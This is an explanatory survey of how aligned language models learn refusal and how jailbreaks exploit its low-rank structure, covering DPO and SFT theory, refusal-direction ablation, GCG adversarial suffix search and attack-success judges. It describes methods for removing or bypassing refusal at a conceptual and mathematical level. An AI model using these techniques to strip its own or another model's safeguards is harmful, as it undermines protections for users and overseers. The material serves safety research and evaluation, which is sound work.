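# Jailbreak attacks that exploit low-rank structure in aligned language models

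## Refusal, activations and white-box attacks

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Companies that turn one into a chat assistant also train it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. Researchers call a model with this training "aligned", although the word also has broader meanings. A jailbreak is any technique that gets an aligned model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

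Many jailbreaks rely only on clever wording. Others exploit how refusal is represented inside the model. In many open models, refusal depends on a small part of the internal state, sometimes on close to a single direction in a space of thousands of dimensions. Structure that occupies few directions is called low-rank. If refusal is low-rank, an attacker with the right access might remove it with little computation, or use knowledge of it to guide a search for prompts. How strongly an experiment supports the claim that alignment training is fragile depends on what the experiment changed, what access that required, and who judged whether the attack worked.

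### How a chat model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a network learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. The resulting base model continues text competently but does not consistently refuse requests. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the weights (the network's learned numbers) to make each token of the good answer more probable given everything before it. If some of those answers are refusals of harmful requests, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), relying on 2023 work by Bianchi and colleagues, reports that making such refusals about 5% of the data is often enough for the model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

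Preference optimisation usually comes next. Each training example now holds two answers to the same request $x$, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to fit a reward model, a second network that gives each answer a score $R(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of a person preferring $y_w$ depends only on the gap between the scores:

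$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to score highly. A penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps it close to a frozen reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model it started from.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised problem has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $\exp(R/\beta)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Turning that around expresses the reward through the model itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same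 request, so the extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that a developer can minimise directly on the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(y_w) - g(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $g(y)$ is the change in the log-probability of an answer $y$ from its reference value. Training increases $g$ for the preferred answer minus $g$ for the rejected one. The average $\mathbb{E}$ is over all pairs. At the start the model equals its reference, so the difference is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a refusal and halves that of the harmful answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the input to $\sigma$ becomes about 0.139 and the loss falls to 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the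 largest updates. This loss now has many variants, and *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) derives a number of them from a single formula by changing what replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

For safety, the preferred answer is typically a refusal. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compared refusals written by people with refusals induced from the SFT model, and chose the model's.

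Results from Olmo 3 Instruct suggest that its refusal behaviour comes largely from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) rather than preference optimisation. Olmo 3 is an open model family with released intermediate stages, which *Olmo 3* (2025) lists as SFT, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which borrows the first two stages, reports that they use 2.1 million SFT examples and 150,000 DPO pairs, of which a safety dataset called CoCoNot supplies 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often the seven-billion-parameter versions gave unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that models should refuse. The base model's rate was 39.0%, and SFT alone reduced it to 3.0% in the Instruct version. DPO then raised the rate in both the Instruct version and the Think version,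 which reasons at length before it answers. The finished Instruct model's rate was 3.9%. Because the stages differ in data as well as method, these results don't isolate the effect of DPO.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) found that DPO on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose preference dataset, erodes refusal that SFT had taught. DPO on preference pairs built for safety gave better results in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a case study in Hausa. Adding it to SFT kept refusal of harmful prompts at 100% and cut false refusals of harmless ones to 11%, although the DPO-trained models wrote less fluent refusals. The study describes SFT as teaching a model how to refuse and DPO as teaching it when to do so.

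Much of a "preference-trained" model's refusal may come from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so an attack that removes the refusal does not necessarily undo the preference training. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) tested models it classified as aligned by preference optimisation (Gemma and Llama) and models it classified as aligned by fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi).

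### Activations, directions and rank

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token starts as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Every layer adds to that vector the output of attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that works on each token separately. The running total at one layer and one token position is called the activation. In the models discussed here, an activation has thousands of entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

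A direction in that space is a vector $r$ of length one. The projection of an activation $h$ on $r$ is the dot product $r \cdot h$, which measures how far $h$ extends along $r$. Many researchers hypothesise that language models represent concepts as directions, and experiments have found candidate directions for sentiment, truth and humour, among others.

To find a candidate for refusal, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations in each set, and subtracted:

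$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}$$

This is the difference of means. For example, in three dimensions, if the harmful average is $(3, 4, 1)$ and the harmless average is $(0, 0, 1)$, then $d = (3, 4, 0)$. Dividing $d$ by its length, 5, gives $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$.

A difference of means shows only a correlation. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in topic and vocabulary as well as in whether the model refuses them, and $r$ reflects all of these differences. It is a refusal direction only if moving activations along it changes whether the model refuses. Arditi and colleagues therefore computed candidates for each layer and several token positions, and kept the one that worked best at reducing refusals of harmful requests when removed and producing refusals of harmless ones when added. They then tested it on requests they had not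 used to choose it. Their central claim is that one such direction mediates refusal in each of the 13 models they studied, though later work disputes how general this finding is.

Directional ablation is the removal step. It subtracts from an activation whatever part of it lies along the unit vector $r$:

$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

With $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ again and an activation $h = (2, 3, 1)$, the projection is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 3 = 3.6$. Multiplying $r$ by 3.6 gives $(2.16, 2.88, 0)$, and subtracting that from $h$ leaves $h' = (-0.16, 0.12, 1)$. The new vector has no component along $r$, since $0.6 \times (-0.16) + 0.8 \times 0.12 = 0$. The third coordinate keeps its value because its axis is perpendicular to $r$. In a real model the edit removes one dimension out of thousands, so it can in principle switch off one behaviour and leave most others alone. The algebra doesn't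 guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

When one direction is not enough to represent refusal, researchers refer to a refusal subspace, which is spanned by several directions. The rank of a matrix, or of a set of vectors, is the number of independent directions it spans. For example, a thousand nonzero multiples of $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ have rank one.

Ordinary rank is a poor guide for real data, because a trace of noise in every direction makes almost any measured matrix full rank. Stable rank is more forgiving. A matrix $A$ has singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give its strength along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the stable rank is

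$$\text{sr}(A) = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with singular values 10, 1 and 1 has rank 3, but its stable rank is only $102/100 = 1.02$ because it acts almost entirely along one direction. With singular values 5, 5 and 5, the rank and the stable rank are both 3. A researcher can compute the stable rank of the change that alignment training made to a weight matrix, or of a table of activation differences. A low value means that the change is concentrated in a few directions. To show that refusal depends on those directions, the researcher still has to intervene on them and observe what the model does.

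### What an attacker can change

An attacker has three places to intervene: the prompt, the activations while the model runs, and the weights. They call for very different access.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets a user send inputs and see outputs, as anyone using a chatbot can. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens. White-box access covers the weights, the activations and the gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would affect another. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three levels and notes that outside evaluators of frontier models often get only black-box access.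 Everyone who downloads an open-weight model has permanent white-box access to it.

To edit activations, an attacker or researcher must be able to run the model and alter the vectors passed between its layers. Customers cannot do this if a company serves its model only through a website.

To change a model's weights, an attacker needs either a copy of them or a service that fine-tunes the model on the customer's data. Some companies sell such a service for models whose weights they keep secret. Arditi and colleagues show that ablating a direction from the activations throughout a model is mathematically equivalent to a fixed edit of its weights, so attacks on activations and attacks on weights overlap.

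Finding a prompt and using it can also require different access. A person may need white-box access to one model to find a prompt, then type it into another model through an ordinary chat window. If the prompt works on the second model, this is called transfer, and it is the main way white-box research could apply to closed systems.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, separate tampering attacks on a model's weights from those on its internal representations, and run nine tampering threats against 21 open-weight models. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, argue that tampering is a useful test even for models that outsiders will never be able to edit, because testers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts and the worst behaviour they find is therefore a lower bound on the worst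 possible. In their experiments, the success of tampering attacks predicted the success of held-out prompt attacks, and some tampering attacks gave a conservative estimate of it. They measured this mostly on models trained to forget hazardous biology, a different safeguard from refusal.

An activation edit that removes refusal is good evidence about how refusal works. It shows that the model still has the capabilities that refusal was suppressing, and that refusal depends on the edited direction. It is weaker evidence of practical danger, because anyone who can make the edit already has the weights and could have fine-tuned the refusal away, and because the edit may produce activations that no typed prompt would produce.

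### Gradient search over text

Automated prompt search against aligned models has its historical starting point in Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced. Earlier jailbreaks had mostly come from people trying out wordings by hand. GCG leaves the request as it is and searches for extra text $s$ to append to it. Its objective is

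$$\mathcal{L}(s) = -\log p(y^\ast \mid x, s)$$

where $x$ is the request and $y^\ast$ is a short opening in which the model agrees to help. A lower loss means that the model is more likely to begin by agreeing. The bet is that a model which has begun that way will usually carry on.

This search is hard because text is discrete. An attack on an image classifier can follow the gradient directly in thousands of tiny steps, because a pixel's brightness can change very slightly. An attack on text cannot do this, because each position holds one entry from a fixed vocabulary and there is nothing between two entries. The number of combinations also grows very quickly with length. Che and colleagues remark that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe.

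GCG uses the gradient to shortlist, for each position, replacement tokens that would probably lower the loss. Because the gradient gives only a linear approximation to a highly nonlinear function, the algorithm then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted replacements, keeps the one with the lowest loss, and repeats. It is called "greedy" because it takes the best single step each time without planning ahead. HotFlip (2017) and AutoPrompt (2020) had already used gradients to rank token replacements. GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly in considering every position at each step, whereas AutoPrompt fixes one in advance. Zou and colleagues found that GCG defeated refusal on most test requests for some open models of 2023, and that the resulting prompts transferred to commercial chatbots at rates that differed greatly between companies.

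This objective measures only the probability of an opening phrase. It has no term for refusal, harm or any direction in activation space, so a prompt can score well and still lead to a useless answer, or to one that starts agreeably and then turns into a refusal. This is one reason some later attacks include an internal quantity, such as the projection on a refusal direction, in the objective.

### Attack success rate and its judges

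Nearly every result in this field comes as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which a stated judge counts the attack as successful. Suppose there are $n$ requests and the attacker may collect up to $K$ answers to each. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge passes at least one answer to request } i\big]$$

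The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals one when the statement is true and zero otherwise. Because a single passing answer is enough, more tries raise the success rate even if the attack is no better. If each independent try has a 1% chance of passing, 90 tries have about a 60% chance of producing at least one pass. Nguyen and colleagues also put 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an open model from 2023, 100 times each at a common default level of randomness. Even without any attack, their model-based judge counted half of the requests as successes.

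An ASR therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. With the same judge, Nguyen and colleagues measured GCG at 18% on Llama 2, 34% on Vicuna and 28% on Qwen3-8B. Without the attack, the requests scored 0%, 24% and 0%, so GCG added only ten points on Vicuna. They adapted the attacks to their available computing power and did not intend these figures to replicate the original results.

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat an attack success rate (ASR) as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds, given a definition of harm, a population of requests and a set of conditions on the attacker. Two ASRs are comparable only if all three match and the judge's verdicts fit the definition. The choice of judge varies most visibly from paper to paper, and different judges can score the same answers very differently.

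The simplest judge is a list of refusal phrases. It counts any answer that contains none of them as a successful attack, even a page of gibberish. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) prints the list it used, following Zou and colleagues. The list includes the words "illegal" and "unethical" as well as obvious apologies, so a fully harmful answer counts as a refusal if it comes with a warning that uses either word. This kind of judge is poorly suited to experiments that ablate a refusal direction, because damaging the part of the model that produces stock apologies would be expected to make them less frequent whether or not anything harmful takes their place.

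For that reason, Arditi and colleagues report both a phrase-based refusal score and a safety score from Llama Guard 2, a model fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Safety classifiers of this sort assess content, but they can still misjudge whether a model complied, since a response may be toxic without answering the request, or may give real help in neutral language. The classifier that comes with HarmBench, a widely used benchmark of harmful requests, reduces this problem. It takes a description of the harmful behaviour as input along with the response, and labels whether the response is an instance of that behaviour.

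The most demanding option is a human or model judge that checks whether the answer supplies what was requested. StrongREJECT is a scoring scheme of this type that uses a language model as the judge. A refusal scores zero. Any other answer is marked from 1 to 5 on how specific it is, $s$, and how convincing it is, $c$, and scores $(s + c - 2)/8$. An answer with marks of 4 and 3 scores 0.625, which passes the threshold of 0.5 that Nguyen and colleagues applied. JADES instead splits the request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer on each.

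*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human labels on 400 answers from five attacks. JADES matched the human label 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. These rates are respectable, but each false positive counts as a successful attack, and an attack that keeps the best-scoring of many answers gives the judge many chances to make that mistake. Three people labelled each answer, and their agreement was 0.823 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the human labels are somewhat noisy too.

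## Theory of why alignment training might act along few directions

Activation experiments can show that refusal in a given model is low-rank, but not how training made it so. One explanation, based on the algebra of the DPO loss, is that any model trained with DPO changes along very few directions. Another, for supervised fine-tuning, is that the low rank comes from the data, because written refusals tend to open with the same few words and so their gradients point in similar directions. The difference matters for defence because developers can vary the wording of refusals fairly easily, whereas a weakness built into the loss would affect every model trained with it.

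### From the DPO loss to a steering vector

When a transformer is about to produce a token, it holds a final activation $h(x)$ at the last layer. Every token $k$ in the vocabulary has an output embedding $e_k$, a vector with as many entries as the activation. The inner product $h(x)\cdot e_k$ is the token's logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\log \pi(k \mid x) = h(x)\cdot e_k - \log \sum_j \exp\big(h(x)\cdot e_j\big)$$

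Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) build their argument on this formula. The sum on the right runs over the whole vocabulary, so it is the same whichever token $k$ is. For a preferred token $a$ and a rejected token $b$, subtracting one log-probability from the other cancels it:

$$\log \pi(a \mid x) - \log \pi(b \mid x) = h(x)\cdot v, \qquad v = e_a - e_b$$

Suppose activations have two dimensions, the preferred token "Sorry" has the embedding $(1, 2)$, and the rejected token "Sure" has $(3, 1)$. At $h = (1, 1)$ their logits are 3 and 4, so the gap is $-1$ and "Sure" is more likely. Subtracting the second embedding from the first gives $v = (-2, 1)$. Moving $h$ by half of $v$, to $(0, 1.5)$, leaves the logit for "Sorry" at 3 and lowers the logit for "Sure" to 1.5, so the gap becomes $+1.5$.

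If each answer is a single token, the DPO loss depends on the model only through this gap. Its gradient at the final activation is

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta\,[h(x)\cdot v - \Delta_{\text{ref}}]\big)\,v$$

where $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is the same gap in the reference model. The factor in front of $v$ varies with the prompt, but it only affects the length of the gradient. Since training moves against the gradient, it would push the activation along $+v$ on every prompt.

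Raina and colleagues conclude that DPO acts as a steering vector, a fixed vector $v^\star$ that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its activations. This gives $h_{\text{DPO}}(x) \approx h_0(x) + \alpha v^\star$, where $h_0$ is the activation before training. Different training pairs have different vectors $v$, but they argue that the combined update is still low-rank if those vectors cluster around a few attributes such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In their reading, DPO teaches a model how to behave and mostly doesn't change what it "believes".

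Raina and colleagues also measured the shift in a seven-billion-parameter Llama-family model. They trained it with DPO on two public preference datasets, OASST1 and Anthropic's HH, and recorded its final-layer activations on held-out prompts before and after. They defined $v^\star$ as the average change, then computed the cosine similarity between each prompt's change and $v^\star$. This is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones, and it mostly fell between 0.92 and 0.96. The square of a cosine gives the share of a vector's squared length that lies along the other vector, so roughly 8% to 15% of a typical change's squared length lay outside the direction of $v^\star$. If every prompt fell in that range, the stable rank of the matrix of changes could not exceed about 1.18. They report that subtracting $v^\star$ from the trained model's activations nearly restored its earlier behaviour.

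### Where the derivation stops

The cancellation works only when both tokens follow the same text. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) rederive the identity in *MetaSteer* and point out that, for longer answers, it holds exactly only at the first position where the two answers differ. Before that position, the answers are identical and contribute nothing to the gap. After it, the model is reading two different texts, so the activations and normalising sums differ and nothing cancels. If two 100-token answers differ from the first token onward, the identity covers only the first position in each.

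The gradient at that one activation still points along $v$. But the loss also has gradients at the activations used to predict every later token, and *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) accordingly writes the full DPO gradient as a difference between the gradients of two whole-answer log-probabilities. How much the diverging token matters is an empirical question. It may matter a lot in safety data, because an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, but two helpful answers to a cooking question might first differ in a word that has little effect on the rest of the answer.

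The vector $v$ also changes with the pair of tokens. A safety dataset might repeatedly contrast "I" with "Sure", which would give the same $v$ each time. OASST1 and HH cover much more than refusal, and their answers can first diverge at almost any pair of tokens. Jafari and colleagues note that the identity does not imply a common direction when the pairs vary, and that a fixed vector requires an extra local approximation.

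The derivation suggests that varied token pairs should produce several directions, but Raina and colleagues found close to one, so something other than the identity is probably producing much of the concentration. They started from a pretrained model, so part of the shared shift could be a general move towards chat-style answers. They measured the cosine between each change and the average change $v^\star$, but not between $v^\star$ and a difference of output embeddings, although the paper's conclusion equates the two. They also report that $h(x)\cdot v$ increased across inputs after training, but for a single token DPO trains the model to increase this quantity, so a model that had learned the preferences in a quite different way would show the same increase.

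A direct test would be to average $e_a - e_b$ over the points where the training pairs diverge and compute the cosine between that average and $v^\star$. A cosine near zero would refute the derivation as an explanation of the shift, even if the shift is real. Another test would be to repeat the training with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled. Any shift that still appeared would have little to do with preferences.

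A gradient at an activation is, moreover, not the change that training makes there. Training adjusts the weights, and the activation moves as a consequence. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that records how each entry of the activation responds to each weight. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on one example changes that example's activation by approximately

$$\Delta h \approx -\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_h \mathcal{L}$$

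The matrix $JJ^\top$ generally stretches some directions more than others. If it multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and leaves the second unchanged, a gradient of $(1, 1)$ produces a change along $-(4, 1)$, about 31 degrees from $-(1, 1)$. Training on one prompt also moves the activations for other prompts, through a product of two different Jacobians. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* gives the equivalent formula for the log-probabilities of the first token, in which a matrix that depends on both prompts multiplies the training signal from one to give the effect on the other. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a similar decomposition for DPO. The push would be uniform, as Raina and colleagues picture it, only if this matrix had much the same effect across prompts and directions, which the DPO loss does not guarantee.

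### What the difference vector does and does not encode

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, analysed the same difference of output embeddings a year before Raina and colleagues. They used a simplified model in which training adjusts activations directly, so the activations change exactly along the gradient. In this model, tokens whose output embeddings align with $e_a - e_b$ gain probability, and these can include unwanted tokens. For example, "No" and "Never" have related meanings, so subtracting one embedding from the other removes much of what they share, and the result may not represent anything like "no".

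Their experiments support this. They trained small models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest (an average over ten runs), and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. The loss still fell because DPO rewards only making the preferred answer more likely relative to the other, which can happen while both become less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* reports the same joint decline in Pythia-410M, a small open model, on full-length answers from HH.

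This can also happen with refusals. When Razin and colleagues used preference optimisation to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. For longer answers, their theory depends on the activations along the whole text as well as the output embeddings. They score each training pair by how similar the summed activations of its two answers are, and removing the highest-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusal. These results support the first step of Raina and colleagues' argument, that differences of output embeddings shape what DPO does, but they count against treating such a difference as an "alignment direction", because here it sometimes moved the model away from the behaviour the developers wanted.

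A more basic problem with a single fixed vector is that its effect on the logits doesn't depend on the prompt, if we ignore the normalisation that many models apply to the final activation before computing logits. Adding $\alpha v^\star$ to that activation changes the logit of token $k$ by $\alpha\, v^\star\cdot e_k$, so the log-odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" change by the same amount whether the user asks how to make a bomb or how to bake a cake.

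A constant shift can still look selective. Suppose that before training these log-odds are $-1$ on a harmful request and $-5$ on a harmless one. If those are the only two openings, the model refuses the harmful request 27% of the time and the harmless one under 1% of the time. Adding 3 to both gives $+2$ and $-2$, or about 88% and 12%. The model now mostly refuses the harmful request and mostly answers the harmless one, but the gap between their log-odds is still 4. The vector raised both log-odds equally, so the difference in behaviour depends on a distinction the model could already make. Normalisation makes the shift vary somewhat from prompt to prompt, but any extra separation would still have to come from differences already present in the activations.

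Raina and colleagues derive a weaker formula from their spectral analysis, $\Delta h(x) \approx \alpha(x)\,v^\star$, in which the size of the shift depends on the prompt. This formula can separate harmful from harmless requests, since $\alpha(x)$ could be large for the former and near zero for the latter. The discrimination then depends entirely on $\alpha(x)$, which the model must compute from the text, possibly in a complicated way. DPO could therefore teach the model a good deal in earlier computation and still produce a rank-one change at the output. To find out how much it taught there, one could replace $\alpha(x)$ with its average and count refusals of both kinds of request. If refusals of harmless requests rose sharply, the claim that one fixed vector captures what DPO taught would be wrong.

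The DPO loss doesn't force a fixed shift in activations. Jafari and colleagues used the standard DPO loss to train low-rank changes to a model's attention weights, which produce shifts that depend on the context by construction. Across 150 concepts and six models, they compared the average shift for each concept with a conventional steering vector built from contrasting examples. The two agreed better for broad changes, such as the output language or format, than for changes such as how an argument is framed. They acknowledge that a shift that agrees poorly with one vector could still fit another well.

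Low rank in activations is also weak evidence of low rank in the weight changes. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released versions of Tulu 3 8B, an open model, before and after DPO. About 81% of the weights were unchanged within a small tolerance, but the matrices of weight changes had on average 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. A sparse change can easily have full rank. For example, changing only the diagonal of a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix alters 0.1% of its entries, but the change can have rank 1,000. Mukherjee and colleagues also found changes in nearly all layers, which fits poorly with Raina and colleagues' description of DPO as confined to the last few. However, the 99.8% figure measures ordinary rank, not stable rank, so one direction could still dominate the weight changes.

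### Repeated openings in supervised refusals

Much of a chat model's refusal may come from supervised fine-tuning, where the preference argument does not apply. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, uses similar algebra for that stage. The loss on the first token $r$ of a written refusal is $-\log \pi(r \mid x)$, and its gradient at the final activation is

$$\nabla_h \ell = -e_r + \sum_k \pi(k \mid x)\, e_k$$

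Training against this gradient pushes the activation towards the output embedding of the refusal's first word and away from the average embedding of the words the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the data starts with "I", the term $-e_r$ is the same for every example. The other term depends on the prompt, but as long as it doesn't cancel the shared term, the gradients point in roughly the same direction.

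To quantify the repetition, write the first tokens of $N$ refusals as a table $E$, with one row for each refusal and one column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row has a 1 in the column of its opening token and zeros everywhere else. No row has two 1s, so the columns are perpendicular to each other, and the squared singular values of $E$ are just the counts $c_k$ of how often each token opens a refusal. The counts add up to $N$, which gives Labunets's lemma:

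$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{\sum_k c_k}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k}$$

If 80 refusals all share one opening, the stable rank is $80/80 = 1$. If they are split evenly among four openings, it is $80/20 = 4$. If the four openings occur 50, 10, 10 and 10 times, the stable rank is $80/50 = 1.6$, although the ordinary rank is still 4. The stable rank depends only on the share of refusals that use the most common opening, so a few rare alternatives to a stock phrase make little difference.

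The lemma is exact for the labels, but it doesn't describe the activations. The gradients at the final activation form the matrix $(P - E)\,U$, where $P$ holds the model's predicted probabilities, $E$ holds the labels, and the rows of $U$ are the output embeddings. Either $P$ or $U$ can obscure the pattern in $E$. Two openings with nearly identical embeddings act almost like a single opening, and an example contributes little once the model confidently predicts its opening, because its gradient is close to zero.

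Labunets states that the derivation doesn't directly cover DPO. The counting still extends to the first token where the preferred and rejected answers differ, at least when every pair has equal weight. Suppose that 80 pairs all prefer an answer beginning with "I", and that the rejected answers begin with 80 different tokens, none of them "I". Each row of the table then has a $1$ for "I" and a $-1$ for the rejected token. The table's stable rank is $160/81$, or about 1.98, and it can't exceed 2 whatever the rejected openings are. Stock refusals could therefore concentrate DPO's gradients too, but the concentration would come from the dataset.

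Labunets tested the account on OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, an open one-billion-parameter model. In one experiment, Labunets took a single small training step on the first token of a refusal, recorded how the activation moved, and then restored the weights. Labunets compared these movements with the differences between each harmful prompt's activation and the average harmless activation. The average of those differences is the difference of means that Arditi and colleagues use as a refusal direction. Both sets had stable ranks of around 1 to 3. In a middle layer, steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. The match was partial, with an average absolute cosine of 0.56 between the main axis of the movements and the refusal direction over seven datasets.

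This is suggestive, but the training steps start from a finished model that already refuses. A step that makes refusal more likely may use the existing refusal mechanism, however that mechanism arose. The low stable ranks are also weaker evidence than they seem. If the activations for harmful prompts all lie far from the average harmless activation, compared with their own scatter, the stable rank will be near 1 whether or not the model refuses the prompts. Comparing prompts on two unrelated topics could give the same result.

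In another experiment, a better test of the lemma, Labunets kept the prompts fixed and changed only the labels. He paired 80 harmful prompts, which the model refuses with an answer beginning with "I", with refusals drawn from pools of one to sixteen different openings. The stable rank of the gradients increased overall with pool size. At the last layer it soon levelled off, because the model's predictions $P$ stayed the same.

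### From the last layer to the middle layers

Labunets's formula for the gradients covers only the last layer, whereas removing a refusal direction from this model works best with one taken from the middle layers. The account therefore needs the concentration to carry backwards through the network. During training, the gradient at one layer is the gradient at the next layer multiplied by that layer's Jacobian, so the question is how much multiplication by a matrix can change a stable rank. Labunets proves that for any matrix $A$ and any invertible square matrix $B$ of matching size,

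$$\frac{\text{sr}(A)}{\kappa(B)^2} \;\le\; \text{sr}(AB) \;\le\; \kappa(B)^2\,\text{sr}(A)$$

Here $\kappa(B)$ is the condition number, the largest singular value of $B$ divided by the smallest, which measures how unevenly $B$ stretches space. The upper limit holds because multiplying by $B$ scales the numerator of the stable rank by at most the square of $B$'s largest singular value, and the denominator by at least the square of its smallest. Applying the same argument to the inverse of $B$ gives the lower limit. If $B$ stretches all directions equally, $\kappa(B) = 1$ and the stable rank doesn't change.

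The factors multiply across layers, so the bound weakens quickly. With $\kappa = 1.2$, one layer can change a stable rank of 4 to anything between 2.8 and 5.8. After eight such layers the factor is $1.2^{16}$, about 18.5, and the limits are 0.2 and 74. The lower limit is then uninformative, because a stable rank is always at least 1.

The proof also assumes that every training example passes through the same Jacobian. In a real transformer, attention makes the Jacobian depend on the prompt, and Labunets presents the theorem as an idealised sufficient condition. To test how well this assumption holds, Labunets fitted one shared linear map from the gradients at layer 15 to those at layer 7. A version restricted to 20 directions kept 99.8% of the squared size of the layer-15 gradients, but its error in reproducing the layer-7 gradients was 59% of their overall size, even on the examples used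 to fit it. This restricted map had a condition number of about 15, so the worst-case bound would still allow a change by a factor of more than 200.

The measured changes were much smaller than that. In the experiment with relabelled prompts, the stable rank of the gradients was 1.9 to 2.5 times higher at layer 7 than at layer 15. A related experiment varied the choice of prompts and also tracked how activations moved after a training step. Unlike the gradients, these movements had a slightly lower stable rank at layer 7 than at layer 15, with an average ratio of 0.83. Variety in the labels does seem to reach the middle layers, but the theorem is too loose to explain why.

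The account predicts that the balance of refusal openings matters, as well as their variety. If two training sets had the same prompts and the same four openings, one split evenly and the other split 50, 10, 10 and 10, the even split should produce activation changes with a clearly higher stable rank and a refusal that is harder to remove by ablating one direction. If the two models came out alike, the balance of first words would not be what matters. The results of Labunets's own fine-tuning runs went in the predicted direction, but those runs varied the number of openings while keeping them balanced, so they cannot separate the effect of balance from that of number.

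If a model trained on refusals with thoroughly varied openings still refused along a single direction, that would be stronger evidence against the theory. It would suggest that the concentration has another source, perhaps a representation of harmful content that the model learned in pretraining and that refusal training only connected to an output. The source could also be later words in the refusals, since Labunets's calculations use only the loss on the first token.

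## Is refusal one direction or several? Experiments that edit activations

The theories of refusal training predict that refusal depends on few directions, and researchers can test this by editing activations. In many open models, removing or adding one direction has a large effect on refusal. Models vary a lot in how much they still refuse after that direction is removed, and later studies have found other directions that also affect refusal.

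### The founding experiment

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the differences of means using 128 harmful requests and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They recorded activations at the tokens that a chat template inserts between the user's request and the model's answer.

Choosing among the candidate directions required a quick measure of refusal. Arditi and colleagues added up the probabilities of a model's usual refusal openings, often just "I", to get $p$ and computed the log-odds:

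$$\text{refusal metric} = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

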